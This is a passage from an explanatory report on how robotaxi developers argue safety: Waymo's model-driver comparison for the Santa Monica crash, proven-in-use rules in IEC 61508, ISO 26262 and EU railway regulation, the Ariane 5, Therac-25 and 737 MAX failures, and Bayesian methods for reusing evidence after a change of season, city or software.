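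The model therefore has a better empirical basis than a fixed delay, but Waymo decides how demanding to make it. Outsiders who hear that a car beat the model need to know how demanding Waymo made it, and they need evidence from people whose reactions were not used to set that standard. *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), which presents a newer and more general driver model, shows how easily the same human behaviour can be used both to set a model and to test it. The model's parameters were adjusted by hand to reproduce human behaviour in two of the three scenarios, so a good fit there is weaker evidence than a correct prediction would be.

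Waymo's test compares how well the car and the model driver avoid collisions in conflicts that another road user starts. *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving* (Reddy, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) finds that virtual testing in general concentrates on collision avoidance and neglects the rest of driving. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) interprets "competent" as skill at handling the car and "careful" as noticing risk in good time. Under these definitions, a test that begins when a child steps into the road measures mostly competence, because a careful driver may already have slowed down.

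### The crash in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that she came out suddenly from behind a tall SUV, and that the car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to Waymo's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Waymo said the difference demonstrated its system's safety benefit.

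The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary account that may change, confirms the 17 mph figure but gives no speed at impact. The automated car had just dropped off a passenger at the school and turned into the next street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last vehicle in the queue and crossed quickly through the gap in front of it. The automated car hit her near its front right headlight, on the side farther from the queue, so she had almost cleared its path. She reported minor injuries. The speed limit was 25 mph, but a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet before the point of impact.

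NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), which opened the federal road safety agency's investigation, mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The agency is investigating whether the car used appropriate caution so close to a school at drop-off time. Waymo's comparison with a model driver can't show whether it did, because it puts the model driver in "the same situation", which includes the same approach speed.

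A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Waymo's statement doesn't give the model's reaction time or the distance at which the girl appeared. Suppose the model driver reacts in one second and then brakes at 7 m/s². To hit her at 14 mph after approaching at 17, that driver must first have seen her about 8.9 metres before the point of impact. With the same distance, reaction and braking, other approach speeds give these results:

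| Approach speed (mph) | Speed at the point of impact (mph) |
|---|---|
| 20 | 20 |
| 17 | 14 |
| 15 | 8 |
| 14 | 3 |
| 13 | Stops before reaching her |

By this estimate, a driver with ordinary reactions who had kept to 15 mph for another 40 feet would have hit the girl at only a slightly higher speed than the Waymo did, and at 13 mph would not have hit her. A slower car would also have given her more time to get out of the way. The Waymo's advantage over the model at 17 mph corresponds to braking about 0.3 seconds sooner, which has a smaller effect than slowing down by 4 mph.

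The same table can support Waymo. A driver doing 20 mph, well under the limit, would have hit the girl before starting to brake. If most people drive up that street at 20 mph or more, she was safer with the Waymo than with an average driver. But Waymo compared its car with a fully attentive driver, who might well have slowed beside a queue of parents' cars.

Besides assuming an approach speed, the comparison assumes that the model driver gets no earlier clue, such as an opening car door. The figure of 14 mph is a single result, like those in Waymo's replays of takeovers. Connected Automated Driving's *Bringing Human Behaviour into Automated Driving Validation* (2026) describes new models from a European project that are meant to represent the diversity of human drivers, and such models would give a range. Waymo describes its model as peer-reviewed, but review of a general model does not check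 the reconstruction of a particular crash.

The missing evidence about approach speeds would be easy to collect. A roadside radar could record how fast people drive past the queue on school mornings, and video could show which drivers are watching the gaps between the cars. Waymo's comparison is reasonable if careful drivers pass at 17 mph, but if most of them pass at 12 mph, the model driver was already going too fast when the girl appeared. Waymo could then check its whole fleet against the same speeds. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces the crash report, in which Waymo told regulators that the car was inside its operational design domain. Waymo's safety case therefore has to cover streets beside schools at drop-off time.

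## When may the record of an older system count for a new one?

Much of a new automated car comes from older vehicles. Its brakes, steering and radar may have spent years in ordinary cars, and some of its software may come from an earlier model. These parts have a record on real roads, which no simulator can provide, and developers want to use it as evidence. An argument that relies on such a record is called a *proven in use* argument.

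Applying an older system's record to a new one is an example of what Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in their templates for safety cases, call "substitution", in which a claim about one object becomes a claim about an equivalent one. They often omit the claim that the two objects are equivalent from their outlines to save space, but say that a real safety case must state and justify it. Two engineering standards and a European law give some idea of what that justification should contain.

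### The hours that the standards require

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, grades safety functions by *safety integrity level* (SIL), from 1 to 4. Each step up cuts the permitted rate of dangerous failures by a factor of ten. ISO 26262 has a similar scale for cars, from A to D. A developer normally meets a level by following the development process in the standard, but under both standards a long enough service record can replace that process.

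| Level | Permitted failures per hour | Hours needed without a failure | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 95% |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 95% |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 95% |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 95% |
| Car level A | 1 in 10 million | 12 million | 70% |
| Car levels B and C | 1 in 100 million | 120 million | 70% |
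| Car level D | 1 in 1 billion | 1.2 billion | 70% |

The hours follow from the zero-failure rule. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use*, a chip maker's guide, derives the figure for SIL 2, and the same formula gives the other figures. Schlummer (2012), a German doctoral thesis on proven-in-use arguments in the car industry, gives the rates for cars from a draft of ISO 26262. An event counts against a car part if the manufacturer can observe it, the part caused it, and it could have violated one of the car's safety goals.

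At 70% confidence, a part whose failure rate is just over the limit still has a 30% chance of a clean record, compared with 5% at the confidence level used for the SILs. Even with this looser test, few developers can accumulate the hours required for level D. A brake component fitted to a million cars, each running 300 hours a year, reaches that total in four years. Driving software in a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis, each on the road for ten hours a day, would need about 330 years without an update.

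Experts also disagree by a factor of ten about how many hours the record needs. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, ask for only 3 million hours at SIL 2, because each level covers a band of failure rates and they use the top of the band. One reason to use the bottom, which Analog Devices suggests, is that a component is only one part of a safety function and should account for only a tenth of the permitted failures. A developer who claims "SIL 2, proven in use" therefore has to say which limit the record meets.

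IEC 61508 also has a much looser rule for "field experience". Schlummer summarises it as requiring an unchanged specification, ten systems in different applications, 100,000 operating hours and at least a year of records. At 95% confidence, 100,000 hours without a failure support a claim of fewer than three failures per 100,000 hours, but even the most lenient reading of SIL 1 allows only one failure in that time.

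For software, accumulating operating hours is easier than showing that they count for a new system. Ladkin and Littlewood hold that they count only if the software receives the same inputs, equally often, in the new use as in the old, and they require the match to be "identical", not "similar". For example, some critical software has a maintenance mode that is switched on by a particular combination of inputs and stops the software from doing its normal job. If the old users never sent that combination and the new system occasionally does, the software will fail there, even though the inputs match in every other respect. Ladkin and Littlewood also describe a developer who assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS in any way. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the program soon stopped working properly.

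No road vehicle could literally meet this condition, because no two mornings on the same street produce identical inputs. *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a 2013 post to a system-safety mailing list, reports a general view that companies would not have good enough data even for SIL 2. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a later specification on reusing existing software, covers proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2.

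### Comparison with a similar railway

European railways have a rule that involves no fixed number of hours. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), a company that makes a significant change to the railway can show that a risk is acceptable by following a recognised code of practice, by estimating the risk explicitly, or by comparing the new system with a *reference system*. The reference system has to meet four conditions:

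- Service has shown it to be acceptably safe, and it would still qualify for approval today in the country concerned.
- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- People use it under similar operational conditions.
- They use it under similar environmental conditions.

If the older system qualifies as a reference, the company may treat the risks from the hazards it covers as acceptable, and may take safety requirements from the older system's safety analyses or record. Where the new system differs, the company has to show that it is at least as safe as the older one, using another reference system or one of the other two methods. If the company can't show this, it must add safety measures for the differences.

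Comparing a new system with an older one hazard by hazard is more useful to a developer than a total of hours. An old train's record can be used for door faults on a new train, for example, even if the new train's brakes still need a fresh analysis. The weak point is that the regulation leaves the company and an independent assessor to judge what counts as "similar". The regulation is stricter when one assessor relies on another's acceptance of the same system, because the functional, operational and environmental conditions must then be "the same".

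Together, the standards and the railway rule yield a checklist of five conditions, each of which a developer can test with data.

| Condition | Data that test it |
|---|---|
| Same function | Requirements and connections of the part in both systems |
| Same version | Part numbers, software versions, settings and change records |
| Same conditions | Range and frequency of inputs in the old service, set against those in the new |
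| Honest failure records | Repairs, restarts, blown fuses and every activation of a backup |
| Enough service | Hours in operation, not time since sale |

More hours make up for a shortage only in the last row.

### How a clean record misleads

Koopman, Kane and Black drew their list of pitfalls from safety cases they had seen. The "human filter" pitfall, in which drivers keep a system out of dangerous situations, is specific to supervised driving, but four others apply whenever a safety case relies on another system's record.

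The *violated assumptions* pitfall occurs when a part reused in a new system meets conditions it never met in the old one. In software, the difference may be the size of a number, the timing of a message or the amount of free memory, and a component with an unrelated job can cause it. The designers may not know they assumed the old conditions, so even a thorough review can miss the assumption. Koopman and colleagues want the safety argument to cover what happens if the system leaves its old conditions. The system could, for instance, detect unfamiliar inputs.

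Ladkin (2013), in *Assessing Critical SW as “Proven in Use”*, uses a hypothetical temperature sensor to show how this can happen to a careful firm. A hundred sensors have run for over half a million hours without a dangerous failure, more than enough for SIL 1 on Ladkin's reading. The supplier then has to replace some discontinued chips with compatible ones, and a new customer installs the sensor in a plant that gets extremely hot for a few hours every day. The old plants got that hot only in emergencies, after which the operators shut them down and the software restarted.

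The new chips tolerate heat less well and sometimes raise four error signals at once. The software can log this twice, but the third time its memory overflows and it crashes. In the old plants, a restart had always cleared the memory before this happened a third time. The sensor now fails every two weeks, about 300 times as often as SIL 1 allows, although the heat is within its specification. The log can't explain the crashes because the logging function itself failed.

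*Discounted failures* are failures of the old part that its record does not show. People rarely take the trouble to report a failure when a backup takes over and the machine keeps running. Koopman and colleagues observe that a machine that keeps recovering from faults can even make its users trust it more. Firms may also prefer to blame the operator. If every investigation clears a component because it has never caused an accident, its record will always stay clean. Analog Devices adds that software faults often vanish and are hard to reproduce, and that some of the units a maker has shipped may be unused spares, so counting their hours overstates the part's time in service.

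The *small change* pitfall is to keep the old record after an update because the update changed little code. One wrong line can make a system fail, and where modules depend heavily on one another, the size of a change is a poor guide to its effects. Koopman and colleagues therefore ask for an analysis of everything the change could affect, which usually requires design documents as well as the code. They see the same mistake in calling a technology "well understood" when a new team is about to build it from scratch. The railway regulation sensibly requires a company that judges whether a change is significant to also consider recent safety-related changes that it had judged insignificant.

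People trust a *familiar part* because of its brand or because it has been in a catalogue for a long time. Developers of automated vehicles use software from the mining industry, laser sensors that suppliers make in small numbers for research, and radars from driver-assistance systems in which a failure mattered less. Suppliers usually customise even proven car parts for each carmaker, so the version in the new car may not be the one with the record. The supplier may also have switched to cheaper materials, or the part may be counterfeit. Some safety cases relied mainly on the maker's reputation for other products.

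Three well-documented disasters show how much the five conditions would have caught.

### Ariane 5: the same software in a faster rocket

Ariane 4 was a reliable rocket, with 113 successful launches and three failures according to *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* (2015). Its successor, Ariane 5, measured its position and movement with an inertial reference unit that ran practically the same software. On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, Ariane 5 veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after the flight sequence began. An inquiry board chaired by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions published its report the following month.

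One of the unit's software routines aligned it before lift-off. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for about 40 seconds of flight so that the launch team could quickly resume a countdown stopped at the last moment. The routine served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off, but the engineers kept it because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. Koopman and colleagues add that keeping it avoided requalifying the unit.

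The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit whole number, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value went over the limit. The unit shut down and sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which processed these as flight data and turned the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The backup unit, which ran the same software, had shut down a fraction of a second earlier.

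The engineers had looked for overflows of this kind and found seven values at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected to save computing capacity, because they believed those three could never grow too large. The value that overflowed was one of the three, and it had never grown too large on Ariane 4.

The software met the "same version" condition almost perfectly, so the fault carried over, but it did not meet "same function" or "same conditions". The routine ran for only about 75 minutes in the air across all 113 successful Ariane 4 flights, but a longer record would not have helped because every flight followed the gentler trajectory.

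The project already had the planned trajectory data for Ariane 5, which would have exposed the problem. But the partners had agreed to leave the data out of the unit's requirements, and the full flight simulations used a model of the unit instead of the real one. After the accident, investigators fed the trajectory to the unit's software and reproduced the failure.

### Therac-25: a fuse that hid the fault

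The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and several of them died. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the standard study of the accidents in 1993.

The Therac-20, an earlier model, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks that stopped the beam if the machine was set up incorrectly. The Therac-25 relied much more on software for this, and some of that software came from the Therac-20. AECL's quality manager learned of the reuse only after the accidents. AECL had left programming errors out of its 1983 safety analysis on the grounds that extensive testing, some of it under field conditions, had reduced them.

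In two accidents in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, the operator selected the wrong type of beam and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. The software did not register the correction, and the machine fired the powerful beam meant for X-ray treatment without the equipment that should have been in its path. One patient received roughly a hundred times the intended dose.

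The Therac-20 had the same fault. At a centre linked to the University of Chicago, fuses blew and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever new students trained on the machine. The problem then stopped for months once the students had learned to use it. After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at the centre, found that editing the entries in certain ways blew the fuses. The students had been triggering the fault, but the hardware had stopped the beam each time, so nobody was hurt and nobody recorded a software failure.

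The missing interlocks were the difference that mattered, and a log of blown fuses, matched with what the students had typed, would have revealed their importance. Anyone who plans to remove a safeguard should first count how often it has been triggered and find out why.

The service record was also too short. *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments* considers the case AECL could have made on 2 June 1985, the day before the first accident. It assumes 11 machines, each treating 20 patients a day for 250 days a year, and about 50,000 treatments so far. By the zero-failure rule, these support a claim of less than one overdose per 16,700 treatments. At 55,000 treatments a year, a record with no overdoses was therefore compatible with a rate of about three a year, and six followed in under 20 months.

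### The 737 MAX: a familiar aircraft and an assumed pilot

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. American regulators had approved the MAX as a new version of a family first certified in 1967, and Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 would need no simulator training. The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled at a high *angle of attack* (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing added a function called MCAS, which automatically moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down.

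MCAS had a forerunner on Boeing's KC-46 military tanker. The MAX reused the name and the basic idea of automatic nose-down trim, but not the tanker's main protections. The tanker's version compared two angle-of-attack sensors, whereas on the MAX a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. According to the US Air Force, tanker pilots could override the system with the control column. On the MAX, pulling the column back did not stop MCAS, although on earlier 737s it had stopped automatic nose-down trim. The KC-46 also had no service record that could have counted for the MAX, because the Air Force received its first tanker in January 2019, almost two years after the MAX was approved.

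Boeing also changed MCAS during development. The original version activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the tail by 0.6 degrees. The final version needed only a high angle of attack, could move the tail by 2.5 degrees, and could do so again five seconds after the pilots had corrected it. An international panel of aviation authorities found in 2019 that the certification documents had not been updated to reflect these changes. This is an example of the small-change pitfall, although the fourfold increase in tail movement was a large change.

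The most important thing Boeing carried over from the older 737 was its reliance on pilots to correct a fault. Crews already trained for a runaway stabiliser, in which the tail's trim keeps moving by itself, and Boeing assumed that they would recognise an MCAS fault as the same problem and correct it within seconds. The NTSB reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the other effects of a failed sensor. In both accidents, the control column shook to warn of a stall and the airspeed readings differed while MCAS pushed the nose down.

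The missing data were on how ordinary airline crews react to a failed sensor and all the alarms it causes. Boeing had a hint of how they might react. A congressional investigation reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation in a simulator in 2012, and had called the outcome catastrophic. The final version of MCAS moves the tail the full 2.5 degrees in only about nine seconds.

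A warning also came in service the day before the Indonesian crash, when another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and saved it by switching off the electric trim. Their written report did not mention that they had done this or that the control column had been shaking, so the maintenance staff and the next crew did not know how serious the fault was.

Applying the railway regulation would probably have exposed part of this problem. It requires the new system's interfaces to be similar to those of the reference system, and the control column no longer did what pilots expected. It also requires that the reference system would still be approved today, whereas aviation rules let Boeing keep some older features of the 737 that would not have been allowed in a completely new design.

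### The cost of refusing old evidence

A developer who responded to these cases by ignoring every record but the new system's own would lose real knowledge. After a part has been in service for ten years, engineers have found faults in it and often fixed them, and replacing it introduces faults that nobody has found yet. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) defends arguments from similar systems as a way to start when data are scarce, but warns that they weaken as the systems diverge.

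Its own example shows how easily a developer can misjudge the divergence between two systems. A hospital's diagnostic tool has been safe for two years, and a new tool shares its model and data checks. Since "only the interface has changed", the developer infers that the new tool is safe. But a quick correction at a keyboard was enough to harm patients in Tyler, so a changed interface should not be assumed safe.

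Strict conditions can also delay safer designs. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) points out that they can keep developers from quickly improving a learned component by retraining it or moving it to a better chip. Suppose a pedestrian detector has run for millions of hours and has a known weakness with people in wheelchairs. Retraining would fix the weakness but break the "same version" condition. A developer would be wrong to keep the old detector just to protect its record, because that record includes the people it failed to detect.

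Ladkin describes how this problem can lose a firm a sale. After repairing its software, the sensor firm gathers another half a million failure-free hours. It then tells a customer who needs SIL 2 that it is 2.5 million hours short, on Ladkin's figures. The customer buys from a competitor that keeps poorer logs but followed the SIL 2 development process, for which IEC 61508 required no service record. A rule that is strict only about service data can favour the firm that has collected less of it.

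The railway's approach of borrowing evidence for one hazard at a time avoids most of this waste. For example, if a robotaxi uses the brakes of an ordinary car, their record can support a claim about how often a valve sticks per hour of driving, as long as the valve is the same and the robotaxi brakes about as hard and as often. The record cannot justify keeping the yearly inspection, because a robotaxi on the road for ten hours a day drives as many hours in a month as a private car does in a year, about 300. It also does not cover faults that a driver used to feel through the pedal.

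*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) finds that standards such as IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 do not specify how much weight to give earlier evidence when combining it with new data. The developer therefore has to decide how much an old record should count once something has changed.

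## How much should experience in another place, season or software version count?

Suppose a town's autonomous shuttle has run from October to March without hitting anyone, and the operator wants to keep running it through the summer. Engineers usually either count the whole winter record, as if nothing had changed, or start again from zero. The winter record should count for something because it comes from the same vehicle on the same streets, but the light, traffic and pedestrians will be different in July.

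Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, object to the strict rule in IEC 61508, which accepts a service record only for an identical system in identical use. They say a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old evidence is only a little less relevant, though it is hard to work out how much less.

Regulators often avoid this problem by asking whether the new situation is no worse than the old one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) gives two examples. French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" to its predecessor, and American regulators give simplified approval to medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Nobody is ever sure of such a claim, so it is useful to ask how much an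 old record should count for someone who is, say, 90% confident that the new situation is no worse.

### A winter record for a summer service

In August 2026, Robab Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Siddartha Khastgir and Xingyu Zhao of the University of Warwick published a method for this in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*. They use a change of season in one city as their example:

1. The assessor describes each season by how often each type of scenario occurs in it. Both seasons may contain the same scenarios in different proportions, so the vehicle's average chance of failure per scenario can differ between them.
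2. The assessor states a prior confidence, θ, that this chance is no higher than a small value, ε. The same θ applies to each season.
3. The assessor states a confidence, φ, that the chance of failure in summer is no higher than in winter. Weather and traffic records can support this.
4. The operator counts the scenarios that the vehicle has completed without failure in each season.
5. Conservative Bayesian inference, here with two unknown rates instead of one, gives the lowest confidence consistent with these beliefs and counts that the summer failure rate is within a target, p.

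The published example uses illustrative values of 1 in 10,000 for ε, 1 in 1,000 for p, 80% for θ and 90% for φ. With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter record, the reported confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 89.9%, and the paper equates those 1,000 with roughly 120 summer ones.

These figures do not fit together, because 120 more clean summer scenarios would raise 84.4% only to about 85.8%. They are also too high. The following beliefs satisfy every condition in the example and give a lower confidence:

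| Possibility | Prior probability | Chance of failure in winter | Chance of failure in summer | Summer within target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both seasons are good | 70% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Winter is hopeless, summer is good | 10% | Certain | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Both seasons just miss the target | 10% | Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | No |
| Winter is perfect, summer just misses | 10% | 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | No |

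This is the worst case that Salako and colleagues had already derived in 2021 for beliefs of this kind. With 200 clean summer scenarios, it gives these results:

| Clean winter scenarios | Confidence that summer is within the target |
|---|---|
| 0 | 82.7% |
| 1 | 80.7% |
| 1,000 | 84.7% |
| 2,200 | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 75.5% |
| 20,000 | 53.1% |

By this calculation, 1,000 winter scenarios count as about 160 summer ones, but they raise confidence by two percentage points rather than five and a half.

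The gain levels off because winter driving can rule out only some of the bad possibilities. A thousand clean winter scenarios make it much less likely that both seasons miss the target, but they do nothing to rule out a vehicle that is perfect in winter and poor in summer. That possibility accounts for all of the 10% doubt about whether summer is no worse. Beyond about 2,200 scenarios, confidence falls, because a very long clean record fits a perfect winter better than a good one. The first clean winter scenario also lowers confidence, because it rules out a vehicle that always fails in winter, which was one of the possibilities with a good summer.

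Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, call these effects "paradoxical" but correct, and trace them to a weakness in the stated belief. Someone can be 90% confident that summer is no worse overall and still think that a perfect winter would probably be followed by a worse summer. They therefore propose a stronger belief, *unconditional improvement*, under which the 90% applies whatever the winter failure rate turns out to be. As the clean winter record grows without limit, the lowest confidence after n clean summer scenarios then approaches

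φ(1 − ε)^n / [φ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − φ)(1 − p)^n]

With no summer driving, this is φ. An assessor who is only 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter cannot become more than 90% confident about summer from the winter record alone, however long the shuttle runs. An unlimited winter record would still cut the number of clean summer scenarios the assessor needs to reach 95% confidence from about 1,730 to about 830.

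The stronger belief, that the new system is no worse than the old one however good the old one was, needs a stronger reason. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of adding an independent safety monitor that can intervene. Unless the monitor introduces a fault of its own, the new system can fail only where the old one did. Better development methods don't justify the same belief, because they make new systems better on the whole, but an unusually good old system may well be better than its replacement.

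### Is the new setting really no worse?

In the Warwick example, the 90% is based on adverse scenarios, such as rain or poor visibility in heavy traffic, falling from 14% of all scenarios in winter to 9% in summer. If the vehicle fails once in 1,000 adverse scenarios and once in 100,000 benign ones, its overall risk would be a third lower in summer than in winter. But 5% of summer scenarios might be of a kind that never occurred in winter, such as crowds spilling off the pavement outside a bar, and the vehicle might fail in one in 500 of them.

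| Kind of scenario | Chance of failure | Winter | Summer as expected | Summer with crowds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse | 1 in 1,000 | 14% | 9% | 9% |
| Benign | 1 in 100,000 | 86% | 91% | 86% |
| Crowds | 1 in 500 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Failures per 10,000 scenarios | | 1.49 | 0.99 | 1.99 |

The weather statistics are correct in both versions of the summer, but in the second the risk has risen by a third. Even an assessor who recognised the crowds as adverse would see no cause for alarm in the total, because 9% plus 5% is 14%, the same as in winter.

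Salako and colleagues give two conditions under which having fewer adverse scenarios means less risk. The scenario types that the vehicle handles worst must be at least as common in the old setting as in the new one, and the mix of situations within each type must be the same in both. The crowds violate the first condition. The second can fail without any new type of scenario, for example if summer rain comes in sudden downpours and winter rain as drizzle.

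The operator can discover within days that the "no worse" belief is doubtful by checking the log for kinds of scenario that are new or much more common. In 200 summer scenarios, the vehicle would meet a crowd about ten times, while the winter log would contain no crowds. Waiting for failures is a poor way to check, because there would be only a 2% chance of the vehicle failing in any of those ten encounters.

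*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) turns this comparison into a rule for how much old tests should count. The rule, developed for nuclear protection systems, divides the number of old tests by the largest factor by which the share of any type of situation has grown. Scooters became 40 times as common at the shuttle's crossing when the school opened, so the shuttle's 10,000 clean passes count as only 250.

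This rule needs no prior beliefs about either setting, but it assumes that the system handles each type of situation equally well in both. It is conservative about anything new. An old record with no crowds in it cannot rule out that the vehicle fails every time it meets a crowd.

The rule also shows where extra testing would help most. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 failure-free tests support a claim, at 95% confidence, of less than one failure per 1,000 demands. Only six of those tests involve one rare type of demand. If that type's share of demands rises from 0.2% to 10.2%, the claim weakens to less than one failure in 25. With 300 extra failure-free tests of that type alone, it would instead be about one in 450. Before relying on its old record in a new city, a developer can likewise run extra tests of situations that are rare at home but common there.

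### Entering a new city

A robotaxi company faces the same problem, but its failures are far rarer. Zhao and colleagues extended their calculation about deaths to a car that moves to a second city. The assessor is again 90% confident that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, but only in the first city, where it has driven 69 million miles without a death. The assessor wants to be 95% confident that it is safer than human drivers in the second.

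| Confidence that the second city is no worse | Further miles needed there without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

One percentage point of doubt adds 19 million miles to the driving required. The last row requires more than the 69 million miles needed in the first city for the same confidence, because the assessor had a strong prior belief about the first city and only the weaker "no worse" belief about the second. Zhao and colleagues think it unwise to discard the old record because of this result, but they recommend comparing the result with an assessment from scratch. If the reasons for trusting the car apply equally in both cities, the assessor should say so, and Salako and colleagues' later version allows for that.

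A regulator should be suspicious of the first row, in which the assessor is certain that the second city is no worse. DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, lets testers use earlier data as a prior but tells them to avoid priors so strong that new tests add almost no information. The assessor's certainty is such a prior, because driving in the second city can no longer change that belief.

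Salako and colleagues suggest using the history of similar changes to justify 99% confidence that a new change is not for the worse. By Littlewood and Strigini's rule for a method that has never failed, a developer would need eight earlier changes, none of them for the worse, to justify 90% confidence, and 98 to justify 99%. The developer would have to judge those changes by fairly common events such as minor crashes, because deaths are too rare. As of 2020, Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on a "no worse" belief.

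Waymo's published reasoning is broadly similar but doesn't use probabilities. Waymo (2023) said that it first sends a small fleet to a new city, where specialists drive the cars by hand. The cars then drive themselves under supervision, while engineers test the software in a virtual copy of the city to measure how well it generalises. Waymo (2025) says that it compares performance in each new city with "a proven baseline", looks for local peculiarities, refines the software where necessary and validates the result on the road and in simulation. *Waymo Discusses How It Knows When Robotaxis Are Safe To Deploy*, from CleanTechnica (2025), quotes the company on its twelve readiness criteria, which are meant to ensure strong performance suited to the places where the cars will run.

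This procedure is better than either extreme because it uses the old record as a baseline and looks for differences. Its strength depends on what the company compares. Before its driverless launch in San Francisco, Waymo was both preparing for the city and introducing a new vehicle. Waymo (2022) reports more than 2.7 million automated miles there in a year, with specialists at the wheel. That is plenty for comparing hard braking or awkward encounters with cyclists. But it is only about 1% of the 275 million miles that the zero-failure rule requires for a claim about deaths, and the specialists could prevent crashes. The evidence for any such claim on the first driverless day therefore had to come mostly from elsewhere.

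Waymo also says that each new city brings fewer local peculiarities. If so, that is evidence that experience transfers between cities, and it is more direct than weather statistics. But common peculiarities show up first, so a falling count is better evidence about those than about rare ones. The count also depends on which cities the company chose, and a low count after ten sunny cities would be weak evidence about an eleventh with snow.

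A developer can at least check the prediction after deployment. Waymo (2025) describes readiness as a forecast that it makes before deployment and then tests against crash data from service. The company's own figures for injury crashes in Austin are so far consistent with the forecast. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo limits its safety claim to "the places where we currently operate", which are the only places its crash data cover.

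### When the software changes

The mathematics of "no worse" arguments began with replacement software. Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% confident that an old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90% confident that its replacement is no worse. Before any testing of the replacement, the worst case consistent with those beliefs is an expected failure rate of 11%, because the replacement could fail every time if either belief is wrong. Ten tests without a failure bring this down to 0.5%, and 1,000 bring it to just over 0.1%. A short test of a new version is therefore well worth running, even after years of good service by the old one, because it quickly rules out a disastrous update. More tests hardly help after that, because the assessor has given no reason to think that either system is better than one failure in 1,000.

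Littlewood and colleagues consider an assessor who knows more about the old system but is certain that the new one is better. They prove that starting from the same prior distribution for both is optimistic, though it may seem cautious. The improvement may have turned terrible systems into mediocre ones, which pass many more tests, so a clean run is weaker evidence that the new system is excellent. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about one in 1,000. After 100,000 clean tests of the new system, using the same prior gives an expected failure rate of one in 112,000, but the worst case is one in 38,000.

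For robotaxis, the main difficulty is frequent software updates. If a developer is 99% confident that each weekly update is no worse than the last, and the doubts are independent, the chance that none of a year's 52 updates made the car worse is 59%. This is not the chance that the latest version is as safe as the first, because a later update may repair the damage, but it shows how quickly small doubts add up. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues call their results a first step towards handling a series of changes. They don't yet have a method for a series that mixes updates meant to improve safety with updates made for other reasons. Making the car less hesitant at junctions, for example, may please passengers but gives no reason to believe that the car is still as safe as before. The Warwick method keeps the software fixed and leaves combined changes to software and setting for future work.

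Developers do have evidence about each update. Waymo (2022) says that it can run a new version through thousands of simulated scenarios within hours. In Bloomfield and colleagues' non-statistical template for arguing that a change is safe, the developer shows that the agreed changes are adequate, that engineers have implemented and deployed them correctly, and that the infrastructure for making changes is sound. Both kinds of evidence can support a "no worse" belief, but someone still has to turn them into a probability that the new version is no worse. One way would be to record that probability before every release and count how often the new version later proved worse on the road. A developer that releases weekly would have 52 forecasts to score within a year, far more than it will ever get from opening in new cities.

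## What happened when robotaxis met conditions they handled badly?

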